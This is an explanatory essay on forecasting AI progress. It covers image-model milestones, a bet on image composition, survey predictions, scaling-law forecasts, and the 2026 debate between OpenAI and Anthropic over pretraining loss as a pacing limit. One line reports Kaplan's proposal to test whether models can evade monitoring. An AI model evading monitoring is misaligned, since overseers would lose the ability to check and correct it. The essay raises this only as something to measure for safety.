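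Unlike DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3, which were diffusion models, GPT-4o generates images autoregressively. Gabriel Goh of OpenAI speculated that this was why it was better at writing text in pictures and matching properties to the right objects. It still garbled the lettering on Willison's T-shirt in an early test.

GPT-4o's image generation returned to the general approach that Henighan and colleagues had measured in 2020, but this doesn't show that their image curves predicted quality. Their models generated tiny images from scratch, while GPT-4o could also use what it had learned from text. OpenAI hasn't published the size, training compute or image loss needed to place GPT-4o on a curve.

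Later versions are clearly better, but the improvement is hard to measure on one scale. In December 2025, OpenAI reran many examples from the original launch with GPT Image 1.5 and found clear improvements, but also remaining errors. Images 2.0 followed in April 2026. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that Images 2.0 led Google's Nano Banana 2 by 242 points on the Image Arena leaderboard, the largest lead recorded there. On the usual Elo scale, that means winning about 80% of comparisons between the two.

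In September 2026, OpenAI described Images 2.5 as better than 2.0 at producing natural lighting, preserving the people in reference photos and following a series of edits. The newest version, Images 2.6, came out on 4 November. OpenAI says it generates images 50% faster, edits more precisely and can make short animations. These are real gains for users, but we can't use them to check a forecast of loss or FID.

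### A bet on image composition

One of the best records of how fast people expected progress to be is a bet by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. In 2022, Alexander tried to design stained-glass windows with DALL-E 2 and found that it often mixed up the parts of a scene. If asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth, it might merge the woman with the bird.

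Alexander expected this to be fixed fairly soon. A commenter called Vitor thought it was a much deeper problem, because the model lacked a real understanding of the scene. In June 2022 they bet $100 on five prompts:

- a stained-glass picture of the woman, raven and key
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat wearing a top hat
- digital art of a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
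- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox wearing lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

The best image model available on 1 June 2025 would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts produced at least one picture that was right in every detail.

That September, Alexander published *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, based on pictures from Google's Imagen. Imagen's operators didn't allow pictures of people, so the prompts described robots instead. Many readers objected to this change and argued that some pictures lacked details the terms required. Alexander withdrew the claim and let the bet continue.

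GPT-4o's image generator, released about two months before the deadline, settled the bet in 2025. Alexander announced the result that July in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

Progress was therefore faster than Vitor expected, but this isn't good evidence that it was faster than Alexander expected, since his claim after three months was too optimistic. The bet also doesn't show why the models improved. Alexander had argued that larger models would fix such mistakes, and GPT-4o may well have benefited from scale, but it also used a different method from DALL-E 2.

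### Survey predictions about music

Surveys of AI researchers give a broader but less precise record of predictions. In 2016, Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, and her colleagues asked researchers when AI could produce a song that experienced listeners couldn't tell from a new one by a particular artist, such as Taylor Swift. The median answer in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* was about 11 years, or roughly 2027. In the group's 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the combined forecast gave a similar milestone at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028.

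Expectations seem to have changed little over seven years that included Jukebox and the rise of diffusion models. Music generators have improved greatly since 2020, and by 2024 Suno could make a whole song with verses and choruses in minutes. But the survey question doesn't specify how many songs or listeners to test, or what counts as passing, so people can reasonably disagree about whether AI has already met it. For now, the surveys don't show that AI music arrived earlier or later than predicted.

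## How forecasters turn loss trends into predictions, and the objections

GPT-3's loss was close to the trend researchers had already fitted, but its scores on particular tasks were much less regular. This makes it hard to predict what a model will be able to do, and even harder to predict when.

### From loss to task scores

For the GPT-3 paper, researchers gave each of their eight models a few worked examples followed by a new problem. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose fairly steadily with model size, but on arithmetic it jumped between the two largest models. The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit additions and subtractions right about half the time and scored below 10% on every other arithmetic test. The 175-billion-parameter model scored 100% on two-digit addition and 80% on three-digit addition. Training the larger model took about 13 times as much compute, which should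 have cut the loss by only about 12% if the text trend held.

Jason Wei and colleagues collected many such jumps in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring creates many of the jumps, because a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum hides steady improvement in the individual digits. But a user who needs the whole sum right still sees a sudden improvement.

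Partial credit doesn't make every task predictable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reviewed existing data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change how performance scaled. Average performance over dozens of tasks is smoother because the jumps come at different model sizes, so a forecast of the average can be accurate even when forecasts for individual tasks aren't.

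### Biological anchors

One way around this problem is to skip individual tasks and estimate the compute needed for AI that can do most human work. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, did this in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.)

Cotra started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, and assumed that a model doing a similar amount of computation could match human abilities. Cotra then used scaling laws to estimate how much data, and so how much compute, training such a model would need, and combined this with other anchors, such as the total computation done by all animal brains during evolution. Finally, Cotra estimated when a developer could afford the training, given cheaper chips, better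 algorithms and bigger budgets. The median date was around 2050, and two years later Cotra moved it to about 2040.

The main objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky made in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), is that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a poor guide to the amount the other needs. The estimate also depends heavily on how long a model has to work before it gets feedback on how well it did. Cotra considered values from seconds to years, and the compute requirement grows in proportion to that time.

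### The Direct Approach

Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI tried to forecast AI progress without relying on comparisons with the human brain in *The Direct Approach* (2023). They interpreted reducible loss as a measure of how hard it is to tell a model's text from a human's.

Imagine an ideal reader who knows exactly how probable each token is in human writing and in the model's writing. When the text is human, each token gives this reader some evidence for that, and the average evidence per token equals the reducible loss. The argument then runs as follows:

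1. Decide how sure the reader must be. Going from even odds to 90% confidence takes about 2.2 nats of evidence, the natural logarithm of 9.
2. Divide by the reducible loss to get the length of text the reader needs. At 0.1 nats per token, that is about 22 tokens. At 0.01, it is about 220.
3. Multiply by a factor for real people, who are much worse at this than an ideal reader.
4. Choose a length of text that would matter, such as a scientific paper, and work backwards to the reducible loss that would let a model go undetected for that long.
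5. Use a scaling law to find the compute that reaches this loss.

If a paper has 5,000 tokens and people need ten times as much text as the ideal reader, the reducible loss has to be about 0.0044 nats per token. The formula published by Hoffmann and colleagues implies that reaching this loss would take about 10^35 operations, roughly 400 billion times as many as training GPT-3 took.

The approach assumes that a model could do a scientist's work if nobody could tell its papers from the scientist's. Barnett and Besiroglu treat the result as a rough upper limit, since a model might do useful research long before its papers could pass for a scientist's. But a finished paper leaves out most of the failed attempts behind it, so a model that could imitate papers might still be unable to do the research.

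The larger objection is that the calculation extends the scaling law far beyond any measurement. If people needed 100 times as much text as the ideal reader, instead of ten, the computing requirement would fall by a factor of about three million. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted Hoffmann's formula in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), and with their constants the same example needs about 3 × 10^32 operations, some 400 times fewer. Hoffmann's fit puts the irreducible loss at 1.69 and theirs puts it at 1.82, a difference about 30 times the reducible loss the model would have to reach.

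### OpenAI's loss figures

Until late 2026, outsiders could rarely compare a leading developer's loss with what its models could do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), reported the log-perplexity (another name for the loss) of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured the base models, before any reinforcement learning, on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training.

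*OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki put an unnamed model with groundbreaking mathematical results at about 0.76. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1, equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among that many equally likely tokens.

GPT-4o, the model whose development Dhariwal led, is at about 0.904, barely better than GPT-4. A test of predicting code can't measure its progress in speech and images. The small gain may also be misleading because GPT-4o uses a different tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the concern that the chart may not correct for this. A tokenizer that divides the same code into 10% fewer tokens would raise the loss per token by 11%, even if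 the model predicted the code equally well.

Two days later, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analyzed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). Cotra also wrote the biological-anchors report. The analysis fitted two straight lines to the loss plotted against release date, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the speed-up ranges from about four to ten times, depending on how METR fits the trend.

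The loss fell unevenly during the slow period, though. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came out within about a year of each other, and the loss dropped by 0.08 between them, which would take more than three and a half years at the fitted rate. After that, the loss hardly moved until GPT-5.2, except for GPT-4.5, which was unusually large. So the chart looks more like a drop, a long plateau and another drop than two different speeds of progress.

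### How a trend by date can bend while the scaling law holds

Suppose a developer's loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05, the round number used earlier. If the developer trains every model with the same compute for two years, its loss stays at 0.91. If it then increases compute 37-fold within a year, the loss drops to 0.76. The loss follows one smooth curve when plotted against compute, but bends sharply when plotted by date.

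The line on OpenAI's chart could have bent for this reason. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, which fits the timing. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

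Anthropic's data gives some support to the idea that OpenAI was catching up. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's suggestion that this may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. A catch-up would probably end once OpenAI had used up its backlog of improvements, so extending the steep line for several years would be a mistake.

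Better data and methods can also change a trend plotted by date. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of each year's public data and training recipes from 2019 to 2025. The newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total reduction is about 44-fold in six years. Patel and Han used at most 10^19 operations per model, so the gains could be quite different for commercial-scale models.

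The bend may also be an artifact of the measurement. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that it was, partly because the training of recent models focuses more on code and OpenAI tested them on code. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase considers this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test data is small.

The obvious check is to plot the same losses against training compute, which Raschka (2026) asks for in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, but OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures. Outside estimates may be poor substitutes. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, far less than outsiders had assumed. Anyone who used those estimates would have put the models at the wrong point on a scaling curve and underestimated the contribution of better methods.

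Forecast dates depend heavily on the choice of trend. Aubard reports that Pachocki discusses a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 as an extrapolation. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the rate since February, but almost three years at the earlier rate. Pachocki doesn't know what abilities a model at that level would have, so even a correct forecast of the loss wouldn't predict when any particular ability would appear. Yudkowsky similarly said that, for the models already on the chart, nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

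### Abilities and loss sped up at different times

According to Techkoll, METR found no acceleration in early 2026 in its own capability index or in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which each combine results from many benchmarks into one score. If loss were a complete measure of ability, these scores should also have started rising faster then.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on three of its four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived. These models generate a long series of intermediate steps before answering. The fourth measure, which didn't speed up, was an index based on WeirdML V2, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. This may be because developers hadn't focused on that kind of task in reinforcement learning.

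Progress also accelerated at different times at different companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's rate of progress on the ECI roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. A forecaster who saw both accelerations might conclude that the industry's progress had become four times as fast, although each company had sped up only once.

OpenAI's models therefore improved faster while their loss was nearly flat, and their loss later fell faster without a matching change in the capability indexes. METR proposed an explanation in a research note on 5 December, which Techkoll describes. Models differ in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra output tokens, for example to reason through a problem. The capability indexes let models use extra tokens, so better reasoning can raise the scores without lowering the loss. If OpenAI relied more on reasoning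 before 2026 and more on pretraining since, overall capability could have kept rising at a similar rate. METR presents this only as a possibility, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its research reports.

### Pachocki's case for loss and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki still thinks loss should be central to forecasting AI progress. He argues that most AI techniques draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data, so how well developers do this is a good guide to where AI is heading. Benchmarks also become obsolete as models master them, while loss has remained useful across several generations of models. Pachocki proposes that developers use loss, along with other measurements, to set common limits that they would not pass until they had shown enough progress in understanding and monitoring their models.

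He acknowledges several weaknesses, as Aubard reports. Companies use different test data, so their loss figures are hard to compare. Loss also leaves out gains from reasoning, and nobody knows the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code.

Jared Kaplan, who worked on both 2020 scaling-law papers and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) still calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. He objects to using loss alone as a limit, because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable while barely changing its loss.

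Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI models shows how large the difference can be. The scores in the table come from Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss in the table but scores 12 points below o3. A limit set between those two models' losses would have allowed o3 and blocked GPT-4.5. The effect is smaller among Anthropic's models, where Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

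Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower limit on what a model can do, but not an upper one. Forecasters therefore have reason to expect a capable model when loss is low, but a flat loss doesn't give them reason to expect progress to stop.

Kaplan has two other objections, which concern policy more than forecasting. Developers could manipulate the loss figure through their choice of training data or test format. A limit on loss might also push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, which could be less safe. He would instead track a capability score for the finished model, test whether it can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research.

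That last measurement also matters for predicting dates. According to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. If that happens, a trend fitted to past dates could underestimate the pace of progress even if the relationship between compute and loss has not changed.

### How much progress loss misses

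Kaplan's examples involve only a few models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress happens without any improvement in loss, using 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. The models were released between January 2025 and July 2026 and have 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date.

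At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A forecaster who assumed that models with the same loss are equally capable would have missed about half of the progress.

Loss was still informative, and together with release date it explained 90% of the variation in scores. This relationship was far more regular than the results for individual tasks, although the models spanned only 18 months. Ivanov got similar results when measuring loss on web text and other data, which weakens the objection that testing on code is misleading.

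Ivanov's estimate implies that a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, but he isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The estimate also comes from a period when developers were free to improve pretraining. Under a limit, they would have a strong reason to put that effort into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning instead, so progress at a fixed loss might be faster than in his data.
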